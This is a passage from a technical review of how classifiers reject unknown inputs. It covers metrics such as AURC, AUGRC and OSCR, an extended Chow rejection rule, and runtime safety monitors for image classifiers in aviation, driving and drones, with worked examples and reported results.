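Rabinowitz and colleagues also discuss an argument from Vaze and colleagues (2022) that a good closed-set classifier with a threshold on its raw outputs is enough to reject unknown classes. A network that distinguishes known classes well may have learned features that also separate unknown classes from them. If so, accuracy would be a fair guide to unsafe acceptance.

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It compared four ways of training a network to recognise kinds of bird, aircraft and car. The unknown classes were other birds, aircraft and cars, with an easier and a harder set for each. The most accurate method, SpHOR, also had the best OSCR result on all six sets under a softmax threshold. Part of this connection follows from how OSCR is defined, because it uses the correct classification rate, which cannot exceed closed-set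 accuracy.

*SmoothOperator* adjusts the training for each photograph, pulling it more strongly towards its own class if it resembles another. With this addition, SpHOR reached 93.3% accuracy on cars, but similar-looking unknowns remain difficult even for the newest methods. On the harder set of unknown cars, its AUROC was 81.6%, so a random unknown car outscored a random known one in about 18% of pairs. Its OSCR score rose only from 78.7% to 79.1%.

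Bisgin and colleagues' dog test shows that accuracy can be a very poor guide to unsafe acceptance. They applied OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine to the same trained network. Closed-set accuracy was 68.9% with OpenMax and 67.9% with the Extreme Value Machine. When the threshold limited unsafe acceptances to 1%, OpenMax still labelled 58.6% of the dogs correctly, while the Extreme Value Machine labelled only 3.1% correctly. Better features may well help, but a buyer who compared the two systems by accuracy would think them nearly equal.

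### The best rule when unknown classes are possible

Chow's rule asks only how likely the top label is to be wrong, assuming that the input belongs to a known class. Narasimhan and colleagues derived the optimal rule when that assumption may be false. It needs one more quantity, the density ratio D, which is how common such an input is among unknown objects divided by how common it is among known ones. With the costs from the earlier examples, the system should reject when

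e(1 − P) + u × o × D > r.

P is the probability of the top label if the input belongs to a known class, and o is the number of unknown inputs the classifier receives in use for each known one. The loss is e for a wrong answer, u for an unsafe acceptance, r for rejecting a known input, and zero for rejecting an unknown one. Without the middle term, this is Chow's rule.

Take a photograph whose top label has a probability of 97%. Unknown objects make up 5% of all inputs, and photographs like this one are ten times as common among them as among known objects, so D is 10. The chance that this photograph shows an unknown object is

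(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34%.

Suppose a wrong answer and an unsafe acceptance each cost 20, and a rejection costs 1. Chow's rule accepts, because a 3% chance of error gives an average cost of 0.6. The true average cost of accepting is about 7: 0.34 × 20 for the chance that the object is unknown, plus 0.66 × 0.6 for the chance that it is known but mislabelled. The extended rule therefore rejects, and would do so even if P were 100%.

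Whether the rule accepts this photograph depends on how common unknown objects are. If they made up 0.1% of inputs instead of 5%, the photograph would have only a 1% chance of showing one. The average loss from accepting it would then be about 0.8, so the rule would accept it.

The extended rule also fixes the two-character reader that accepted a signal of 40. The reader's known signals follow bell curves centred at 0 and 4. Suppose that 5% of marks are foreign and equally likely to produce any signal from −50 to 50. Chow's rule accepts 98.5% of the foreign marks, because it rejects only the narrow band where the two characters are hard to tell apart. The extended rule accepts only signals between about −2.4 and 1.2 and between about 2.8 and 6.4, so it accepts 7.3% of the foreign marks. It also rejects about 0.8% more of the genuine characters, those with signals far from the centre of their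 own curves.

Adding the two terms lets the designer watch for both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors, though designers of runtime monitors disagree about which to watch for. An input that is only slightly suspicious on both counts can still deserve rejection.

### Estimating what unknown objects look like

The designer in that example knew the distribution of the foreign marks, but a real designer has to estimate D without knowing which unknown classes will appear. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using estimates is bounded by the errors in the label probabilities and in the density ratio. The error in the density ratio is harder to control.

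One approach needs only examples of known classes. The designer replaces the density ratio with an existing score for how unusual an input looks, so the method works only as well as that score does. In tests on ImageNet, the better of two such rules beat a plain softmax threshold on five of eight sets of unknown images. It did worse on the other three, including ImageNet-O, where its combined risk was 0.378, compared with 0.325 for the softmax threshold. Combined risk counts wrong answers and accepted unknowns over the full range of rejection rates, so lower is better.

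The other approach learns from unlabelled photographs that a deployed system has received, some of them showing unknown objects:

1. Train an additional output to distinguish these photographs from known training examples. From it, calculate M, the density of a photograph in the mixture divided by its density among known objects.
2. Average M over photographs that certainly show known objects. Their D is zero, so the average gives the share of known objects in the mixture.
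3. Use that share to convert M into D for each new photograph.

If 95% of the mixture is known, M equals 0.95 + 0.05 × D. A photograph with an M of 1.45 then has a D of (1.45 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 10, as in the example above. Dividing by 0.05 also magnifies errors. If M is too high by 0.05, D is too high by 1. At the costs used here, that is enough to reject a photograph even when it certainly shows a known object and its label is certain. Rare unknown objects are therefore hard to learn from, even with plenty of unlabelled data.

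The unknown objects in the mixture also have to match those in the test. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it with photographs of house numbers as the unknowns. The combined risk was 0.221 when the mixture included house numbers. It was 0.289 or 0.315 when the mixture included other images instead, even though unknown images then made up 90% of the mixture rather than 10%. The better rule based on known classes alone had a risk of 0.205, so the additional data did not help here. When the unknowns were photographs of places, a mixture that included such photographs lowered the risk to 0.199, compared with about 0.32 for the rules that used only known classes.

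Examples of unknown classes have a similar effect when a designer uses them to train the classifier itself. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit network trained to reject letters also rejected photographs, but one trained to reject photographs did not reliably reject letters. They attribute this to the letters' resemblance to digits, which makes letters harder to learn to reject.

Training a network to reject inputs that resemble its known classes is not enough to make it reject other inputs equally well, though. In Bisgin and colleagues' dog test, the examples for rejection were other four-legged animals. As expected, a network that had never trained on them was worse at rejecting them than at rejecting objects such as vehicles and food. With 1% of the unknowns accepted, it labelled 19.1% of the dogs correctly when the unknowns were animals and 31.9% when they were objects. Training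 with the Entropic Open-Set loss raised these figures to 60.5% and 40.8%, so the network was now better at rejecting the animals than the objects. Bisgin and colleagues could see this only because they had kept some unknown classes out of both training and tuning. A test with new photographs of the same four-legged animals would have produced only the 60.5% figure.

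## Image benchmarks that score every rejection threshold

Researchers who propose a new confidence score usually don't know which threshold an operator will choose for it, so many image benchmarks average results over every possible threshold. This average has the same drawback as AUROC for an operator who has to use just one threshold.

### A shared test for rival scores

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores from four research fields that had been using separate tests. Studies of misclassification, selective classification and uncertainty nearly always took test images from the same source as the training images, while studies of out-of-distribution detection used only images of new classes.

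The simplest score was the largest softmax probability. Another measured how evenly the network spread its probability over the labels. Monte Carlo dropout ran the same network 50 times with random parts switched off and combined the results. ConfidNet, an addition to the classifier, learned to estimate the probability the classifier gave the true label. The Mahalanobis score measured how far a picture's features lay from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how the features vary together.

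Jaeger and colleagues used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. Besides ordinary test pictures, they used three kinds of changed data:

- Corrupted pictures had one of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at five strengths.
- Sub-class shifts showed a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a new breed of ape or tissue from another hospital.
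- New-class shifts showed objects from unknown classes.

No published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. The largest softmax score, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, was best or close to best on ordinary pictures and on every shift except new classes. The table shows results for a vision transformer (a type of neural network) trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Each number is the error rate among accepted pictures, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

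| Test pictures | Largest softmax score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unfamiliar forms of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The values in the last three rows are so high partly because every picture of a new class counts as a failure. Those rows matter most for unsafe acceptance, and neither score was better in all three.

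The method used to produce a confidence score can also change the classifier's accuracy. ConfidNet ranked errors better than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate, which left fewer errors to detect. Jaeger and colleagues wanted a single measure that counted both effects. On that measure, dropout did better on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073 (lower is better).

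They also measured the error caused by softmax scores that tie because they round to 1. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, about 82% of the vision transformer's scores on CIFAR-10 tied this way. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic lowered the average error rate from 0.0035 to 0.00095 with the same network and labels.

### Errors as a share of accepted cases or of all cases

The table reports the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead. This averages generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of cases, including rejected ones.

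Suppose a classifier makes five predictions, one of them wrong, and they are sorted from most to least confident. A system can accept only the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. The table gives both kinds of risk at each of these five levels, along with the simple mean of each risk across the levels.

| Place of the error | Selective risk | AURC | Generalised risk | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
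| First | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.457 | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.157 | 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.12 |
| Last | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 | 0.04 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 | 0.04 |

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, computes AURC as a simple mean like this one. The published definitions are integrals over coverage c:

AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc and AUGRC = ∫₀¹ G(c) dc,

where R is selective risk and G is generalised risk, which equals c × R(c). Traub and colleagues show that the second integral depends only on the accuracy a and on the AUROC with which the score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

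AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

This is half the chance that two randomly drawn predictions are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and it has the higher score. For the five predictions, the formula gives 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02, each 0.02 below the corresponding simple mean. With 10,000 predictions and the same accuracy, the gap would be only 0.00001.

Both averages depend on accuracy as well as ranking. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore mainly uses excess AURC, which is AURC minus the value a perfect ranking would have at the same accuracy. In the five-prediction example, the best possible value is 0.04, so the excess is 0.417, 0.117 or 0, depending on the ranking. Traub and colleagues cite evidence that excess AURC still varies with accuracy. Subtracting the best possible AUGRC leaves only the first term of their formula, which includes accuracy as a known factor.

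### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives confident errors too much weight. With 1,000 predictions ranked by confidence, an error in the top-ranked prediction adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC. About 39% of the top-ranked error's contribution to AURC comes from coverage levels of 1% or less, and hardly anyone would run a system at such low coverage.

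As a result, AURC can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse. In the following example, three systems each make ten predictions.

| System | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Error rate, top 3 accepted | Error rate, top 8 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 | 33% | 12.5% |
| Y | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 | 0% | 25% |
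| Z | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 | 0% | 37.5% |

Z is less accurate than X and ranks its errors less well, yet it has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a classifier to abstain on doubtful images, gave higher accuracy and a better ranking of errors than a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. They traced the worse AURC to a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled test images.

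A single mislabelled picture can substantially raise AURC. If the most confident of 10,000 correct predictions is marked wrong by mistake, AURC rises by about 0.001, while AUGRC rises by only 0.0001. For comparison, every score that Jaeger and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier, had an AURC between 0.005 and 0.0065.

Weighting confident errors heavily still makes sense when high confidence triggers an action. Suppose a system acts alone on its three most confident predictions and sends the other seven to a person, who can correct any errors. X gets one of the first three wrong, while Y and Z get none wrong, so Z is safer than X despite its lower accuracy. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) similarly note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that low risk often takes priority over high coverage in high-stakes uses such as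 diagnosis.

AURC's weights come from dividing by the number of accepted cases, so they don't reflect how much harm an error does. Liang and colleagues also report a partial average, which covers only the range up to a chosen coverage, such as 10%. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when some levels of coverage are irrelevant. A partial average lets the tester choose the range that matters, and a penalty for each type of error can account for the harm.

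Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three differed between the two rankings on five of the datasets. This was partly because each metric was also used to select some of the training settings, but the rankings still differed when the settings were identical. On BREEDS, a collection drawn from ImageNet, one dropout score was fifth by AURC and ninth by AUGRC. The differences in AUGRC were tiny, however, with 0.00686 for fourth place and 0.00698 for ninth.

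### What an average can hide

Both averages can mislead an operator about performance at the threshold in use. X and Y have the same AUGRC, but X is much worse when the system accepts three predictions and better when it accepts eight. Y has half X's AURC but twice X's error rate when the system accepts eight.

Liang and colleagues found a much larger gap with a highly accurate ImageNet classifier. They mixed 50,000 ordinary test pictures with 17,256 pictures of unknown classes. One of their scores was the margin, the difference between the two highest raw outputs.

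| Average selective risk | Largest softmax score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Over all coverage levels (AURC) | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Up to 10% coverage | 0.131 | 0.010 |

Over the full range of thresholds, the two scores look almost equal. When only the most confident 10% of the pictures or fewer are accepted, the softmax score has about 13 times the error rate of the other score. Without the unknown classes, the softmax score's average error rate over that same range was 0.032, so most of those errors were probably unsafe acceptances.

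An average over all thresholds also does not settle which threshold to use. Gogulapati combined two confidence scores with a distance score on CIFAR-10, and the combined score had an AUROC of 0.88. With 1,000 labelled pictures for calibration and a 5% limit on risk, the method accepted 81% of the test pictures. With 250, it could not guarantee the limit at any threshold, so it accepted none. Both cases used the same ranking of pictures and differed only in the amount of calibration data, though the results come from one training run of one network.

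In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold alongside any average. They also criticise the common practice of setting a new threshold for each set of unknown images. A deployed system applies one threshold to every input, so testers should set the threshold without using the final test sets and then apply it to all of them.

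Like accuracy, AURC and AUGRC cannot measure unsafe acceptance if the test set contains only admissible inputs. Adding inadmissible inputs is not enough if the metric combines unsafe acceptances with wrong answers on admissible inputs. In the example of 10,000 inputs, System B accepted 9,655, including 50 wrong answers on admissible inputs and 5 inadmissible inputs. A second system could also accept 9,655, but with 5 wrong answers on admissible inputs and 50 inadmissible inputs. Both would have a selective risk of 0.57% and a generalised risk of 0.55%, but the unsafe acceptance rate would be 5% for System B and 50% for the second system.

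To separate unsafe acceptances from errors on known classes, a tester has to label which inputs the system should reject. Jaeger and colleagues do this for new classes. They count every new-class picture as a failure and exclude the classifier's errors on known classes, so every remaining accepted failure is an unsafe acceptance. The resulting area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) still depends on the share of new-class pictures in the test. The Open-Set Classification Rate curve avoids this by measuring inputs from known and new classes separately.

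### Whether rankings survive a change of data

The score that works best on one kind of data may be mediocre on another. Liang and colleagues tested a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples. By AURC, it ranked eighth of ten on ordinary ImageNet pictures and first when they added pictures of unknown classes. The margin score ranked first on the ordinary pictures, third when they added unknown classes, and first or tied for first when they added corrupted pictures of known classes.

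Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, found a similar reversal without any new classes. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the largest softmax score did better than a nearest-neighbour score, with an AURC of 0.033 against 0.040. When they added sketches of the same classes, the nearest-neighbour score did better, with 0.072 against 0.082. For this classifier, the same score was best on all four test sets. It combined the margin with a comparison of the distances to training examples the classifier had labelled correctly and to those it had labelled incorrectly. Each changed test set still included the ordinary pictures, which makes reversals less likely. On Amazon product reviews, the order of the 13 scores barely changed when they added reviews by different users.

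A change of hospital had a larger effect. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by AUGRC on tissue images. On images from the hospitals used for training, the Deep Gamblers score tied for first (0.0035) and the largest softmax score tied for ninth (0.0081). On images from another hospital, the softmax score tied for second (0.091) and the Deep Gamblers score fell to eleventh (0.124). Deep Gamblers changes how the classifier trains, so some of the drop may come from lower accuracy.

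Liang and colleagues describe another weakness of comparisons that use softmax scores. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged but can reorder the softmax scores. Suppose a classifier has four labels. For one picture, the top output is 2 above each of the other three. For a second picture, it is 1 above the runner-up and far above the rest. The softmax scores are 71% and 73%, so the second picture looks safer to accept. If all the outputs double, the scores become 95% and 88%, and the first picture looks safer. Doubling does not change the order of the margins between the top output and the runner-up.

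The ranking of two scores can change when only the proportions of each kind of picture change. For example, a score might separate right from wrong answers perfectly among foggy pictures and perfectly among blurred ones, but rate every foggy picture above every blurred one. Its AUROC is 1 within each group. If half the pictures are foggy and half the answers in each group are wrong, its overall AUROC is only 0.75, because it ranks wrong answers on foggy pictures above right answers on blurred ones. A second score with an AUROC of 0.9 both within and between groups would have a lower AUROC than the first in each group but a higher one overall.

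Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, used corrupted ImageNet pictures to test whether a score that is ahead in every group stays ahead when the mix of groups changes. They sorted the corruptions into four families and found 15 comparisons in which one score was ahead in every family. All 15 held on separate test data for every possible mix of the families. When they treated the 15 corruption types as separate groups, one score was ahead in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of these held for every mix, three were undecided, and one reversed by at least 0.05 in AUROC for some mix. The results are reassuring for new mixtures of the tested corruptions, but they do not cover other corruptions.

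The risk can rise even if the same confidence score remains the best. In Heng and Soh's tests, the margin's AURC rose from 0.023 on ordinary pictures to 0.055 when they added corrupted ones. Lower accuracy explains part of such increases, but the ranking of errors can also get worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compare each classifier with a perfect ranking of its own errors. The gap between the two widened as the distribution shift became more severe, so rejecting the least confident inputs removed fewer of the errors that a perfect ranking would have caught. Both works recommend pairing selective prediction with a more robust ranking or a safeguard that detects the shift.

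## Runtime monitors in safety-critical systems

Engineers of aircraft, trains and cars often add a runtime monitor, a program that checks a component while it is in use and blocks outputs that seem unsafe. When the monitor blocks a wrong label, the system receives no label rather than a corrected one.

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, explain why withholding a label can be safer than giving a wrong one. A wrong label is a "content failure", and the brakes or the autopilot act on it because it looks like any other label. A missing label is an "omission failure", which the rest of the system can detect at once and handle with a fallback, such as slowing down. Ideally, a fail-controlled classifier would give either the correct label or none.

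### How SPROUT decides what to block

SPROUT, the monitor that Zoppi and colleagues built, needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It works in four steps:

1. The classifier labels an input and gives a probability for each possible label.
2. SPROUT computes a set of uncertainty measures from the input, the probabilities or both.
3. A second classifier, the adjudicator, reads only these measures and decides whether the label is probably wrong.
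4. SPROUT passes the label on or omits it.

There are nine types of measure. Two use the classifier's probabilities, one taking the highest and the other measuring how evenly they are spread. Two use only the input. One counts the features outside their usual range, and the other measures how badly a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs rebuilds this one. A fifth checks whether the classifier gives the same label to the nearest training examples. The other four require training additional classifiers, and use their uncertainty or their agreement with the main one.

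The adjudicator in the 2023 tests was a random forest of 30 trees. It was trained on more than 13 million labelled examples from 29 datasets and tested on four others. Because its inputs are uncertainty measures and not the original data, a developer can reuse it for a new task.

The wrapper divides the classifier's accuracy α and its error rate ε into two parts each:

α = α_w + φ_c and ε = ε_w + φ_m.

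Here α_w is the accuracy after wrapping, φ_c the share of inputs whose correct label is omitted, ε_w the share still misclassified and φ_m the share whose wrong label is omitted. All four are shares of all inputs, so ε_w is the generalised risk in AUGRC. Wrapping can lower ε_w but cannot raise accuracy.

One of the less successful tests used a decision tree on UNSW-NB15, a collection of normal and hostile network traffic. The reported rates give these results for 10,000 records:

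| | Passed on | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 8,020 | 500 |
| Wrong labels | 740 | 740 |

Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.2%, and the error rate among accepted records fell from 14.8% to 8.4%. Half the errors were still accepted, and only 60% of the omissions prevented an error.

The best result came from logistic regression on SDN20, another traffic dataset. The classifier mislabelled 22.63% of the records. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the labels, including all the wrong ones, so it withheld almost no correct labels.

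Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, report the same figures for SDN20, so they don't count as a second confirmation. They also tested SPROUT on image classifiers, training the adjudicator on three image collections and testing it on a fourth. For one network on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, residual misclassification fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. SPROUT caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, but only a small share on a flower collection and on FER2013, a collection of facial expressions.

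SPROUT also did less well with classifiers that learn without labels. It missed a substantial share of their errors on HAI Pressure, a set of readings from an industrial control system, though Khokhar and colleagues report that it at least halved them. Wrapping a classifier in SPROUT made classification four to five times slower, which could rule it out for systems with tight deadlines.

Every record and picture in these tests had a correct label, so the tests all measure accepted errors. The adjudicator for labelled tables relied mostly on agreement between classifiers. By the paper's measure of importance, comparisons with additional classifiers accounted for about 87% of the total, and the two measures based only on the input for about 5%. An adjudicator trained on unknown classes might weight them differently. Khokhar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested most confidence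 estimates only on familiar kinds of input, and that there is no best practice yet for unknown ones.

### Counting harm instead of errors

SPROUT's quantities treat every error as equally bad. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can take account of consequences. They give each prediction a safety score for what happens afterwards and a mission score for how much of its job the system gets done. Averaged over the test inputs:

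- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect predictions minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If every error counts as 1, safety gain equals φ_m, residual hazard equals ε_w, and availability cost equals φ_c.

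Guerin and colleagues note that misreading a 30 limit as a 20 limit puts a car in less danger than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Suppose a sign reader labels 960 of 1,000 signs correctly. It mistakes one speed limit for another on 30 signs, and the last 10 are "road closed" signs, which it never learned and labels as speed limits. Suppose also that each confused speed limit has a harm score of 0.1 and each accepted "road closed" sign has a score of 1. Two monitors each block 30 of the 40 wrong labels, along with 20 correct ones.

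| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Confused speed limits blocked | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| "Road closed" signs blocked | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Detection accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Safety gain | 0.0048 | 0.0111 |
| Residual hazard | 0.0082 | 0.0019 |
| Availability cost | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Both monitors are correct on 970 of the 1,000 labels, but A leaves more than four times as much hazard as B. A's unsafe acceptance rate is 80%, compared with 10% for B.

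Researchers can also use the measures to trace a failure to an accident. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while smoke, sun flare or some other fault degraded the camera picture. A monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

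| What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard when hazard is measured by errors, with little availability cost, but it prevented only about 4 of 8 collisions. The availability cost was higher in the collision test because an emergency stop ended the run, so one false alarm could cut the car's whole remaining journey. A real car could presumably drive on afterwards, so the figure of 0.800 probably overstates the loss, but an error count for single pictures would not measure this loss at all.

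### Should a monitor look for errors or for unfamiliar inputs?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, the same four researchers (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argue that a monitor's task is to catch the model's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs, a common design, is only a rough substitute. They define the model scope as the set of inputs a particular model labels correctly. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this scope and reject all others.

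Their example is a network that is 93.7% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 80.4% accurate after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose it receives 5,000 pictures of each kind, and a monitor recognises and rejects every brightened picture. This blocks 980 errors but also 4,020 correct answers. The monitor still accepts the network's 315 errors on ordinary pictures, because those pictures are familiar. A monitor can therefore detect every unfamiliar input and still be poor at detecting errors.

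It is also unclear which pictures count as unfamiliar. At higher brightness levels, accuracy drops to 55.2% and then 37.9%, and nothing in the data marks the level at which a picture stops being familiar. An error is easier to define, at least when the tester has the right labels. Guérin and colleagues compared detecting unfamiliar inputs with detecting errors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. They conclude that good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the monitor best at catching errors.

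They make an exception for new classes. A model can't be right about a class it doesn't know, so rejecting such an input never discards a correct answer. For unknown classes, the two targets conflict only over familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The harder cases are inputs that the model could classify correctly but that come from conditions the system wasn't designed for.

### Right answers outside the operating conditions

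Safety regulation starts from what a developer can demonstrate before a system enters service. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. This definition comes from 2024 guidance by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). EASA adapted the term from automated driving for use in machine learning.

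In *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". That evidence does not cover inputs from outside the domain, so even if the model answers one of them correctly, nobody has shown that it will answer the next one correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such inputs should not reach the model at all, and they treat any correct answers to them as outside the model's scope.

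In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence, with a second proposal planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how the whole system operates into assurance evidence for its machine-learning component.

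Dario and colleagues had to do this for a program that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their domain required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position and attitude within set limits, such as a roll of no more than 10° and a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. Only 64% of the training pictures in the dataset they used met the position and attitude limits, and they removed the rest. The pictures had no weather records, so the domain monitor could check only position and attitude.

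They combined it with two other monitors. One rejected pictures with extreme brightness, saturation, edge content or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The other flagged likely errors by comparing the detector's internal features with those of correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures and counted every error as 1. The last column, calculated from the paper's rates, gives the share of rejected pictures on which the detector was wrong.

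| Monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Operating domain | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Picture properties | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Likely errors | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together the three monitors roughly halve the residual hazard, but they reject 41% of the pictures. Rejecting the same share at random would lower the hazard to about 0.120. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that pass all three monitors, compared with 20.2% of all pictures without monitoring. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

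The domain monitor is poor at catching errors. It rejected 20.5% of the pictures, but the runway detector was correct on 78% of those. Under Guérin and colleagues' standard, these rejected correct answers are false alarms. If the declared domain is the standard, every picture outside it is inadmissible, and accepting one is an unsafe acceptance even when the detector locates the runway correctly. Both counts are useful, but a single "false alarm" figure cannot report both.

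Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, who wrote the 2022 argument with one other researcher, also co-wrote the runway study, which uses all three monitors in sequence. A second test with corrupted pictures supports this approach. Under the strongest random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures. The monitor for likely errors left a residual hazard of 0.769, presumably because it depends on features that the noise had also distorted. The monitor for picture properties rejected every picture, which removed the hazard but left the system unable to provide any service. An error count is a good way to evaluate a monitor, but a monitor that relies on the model's own features may fail in the same conditions as the model.

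### Why an average is not enough for a landing

The second runway test applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths each, for 15 conditions. With the monitors for picture properties and likely errors combined, the residual hazard averaged 0.062 and was highest, at 0.275, under medium frosted blur. The average is low partly because the monitors rejected all or nearly all pictures in six conditions, which reduced the hazard there to zero.

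These conditions can persist from one picture to the next. If an aircraft's camera frosts over, most of the pictures on that approach will have the same fault. Suppose that 1% of accepted pictures are wrong on average. One picture in every hundred could be wrong on each landing, and the autopilot might smooth out these errors by comparing successive pictures. Alternatively, every picture could be wrong on one landing in a hundred. The average risk is the same, but only the second system repeatedly gives an aircraft a false runway position with nothing to check it against. A limit on the risk in the worst condition would distinguish the two systems.

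A small risk per input adds up over long use. If a monitor accepts one in 1,000 inadmissible inputs, and a fleet of vehicles encounters 2,000 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86%, assuming the failures are independent. Whether an unsafe acceptance rate is low enough therefore depends on how many inadmissible inputs the system will encounter and how much harm one can do.

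A limit on the worst case covers only the conditions that the tester thought to include. A monitor can meet this limit by rejecting everything, so there must also be a limit on how much the monitor reduces availability.

### When rejection is the dangerous choice

Omitting an output is safe only if the system can operate safely without it. Khokhar and colleagues compare several kinds of transport. A car can occasionally do without a traffic-light reading if a later one arrives in time for it to brake. Railway components must send regular messages, and the system treats a component as broken if it sends none for many cycles, so frequent rejections could take a working classifier out of service. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a way to continue without the missing output.

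Under Chow's rule, the confidence threshold falls as the penalty for rejection rises. If an error has a penalty of 20 and stopping on an empty road has a penalty of 1, the threshold is 95%. In fast traffic, where a sudden stop might have a penalty of 10, the threshold is only 50%. If stopping is as dangerous as an error, the threshold is zero and the rule never rejects. Changing the threshold then can't make an unreliable classifier reliable, so the designer has to provide a safer fallback, such as a second sensor or a driver with enough time to take over.

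The pedestrian simulation's safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so it would not have changed if a following car had hit the braking car from behind.

Guerin and colleagues tested emergency landings by drones and took into account that rejecting a landing zone can also be dangerous. In their test, the drone has lost track of its position and uses a camera picture to choose a landing zone away from roads and buildings. A monitor examines each candidate zone at higher resolution and rejects it if any part looks forbidden. If no zone remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be above a road.

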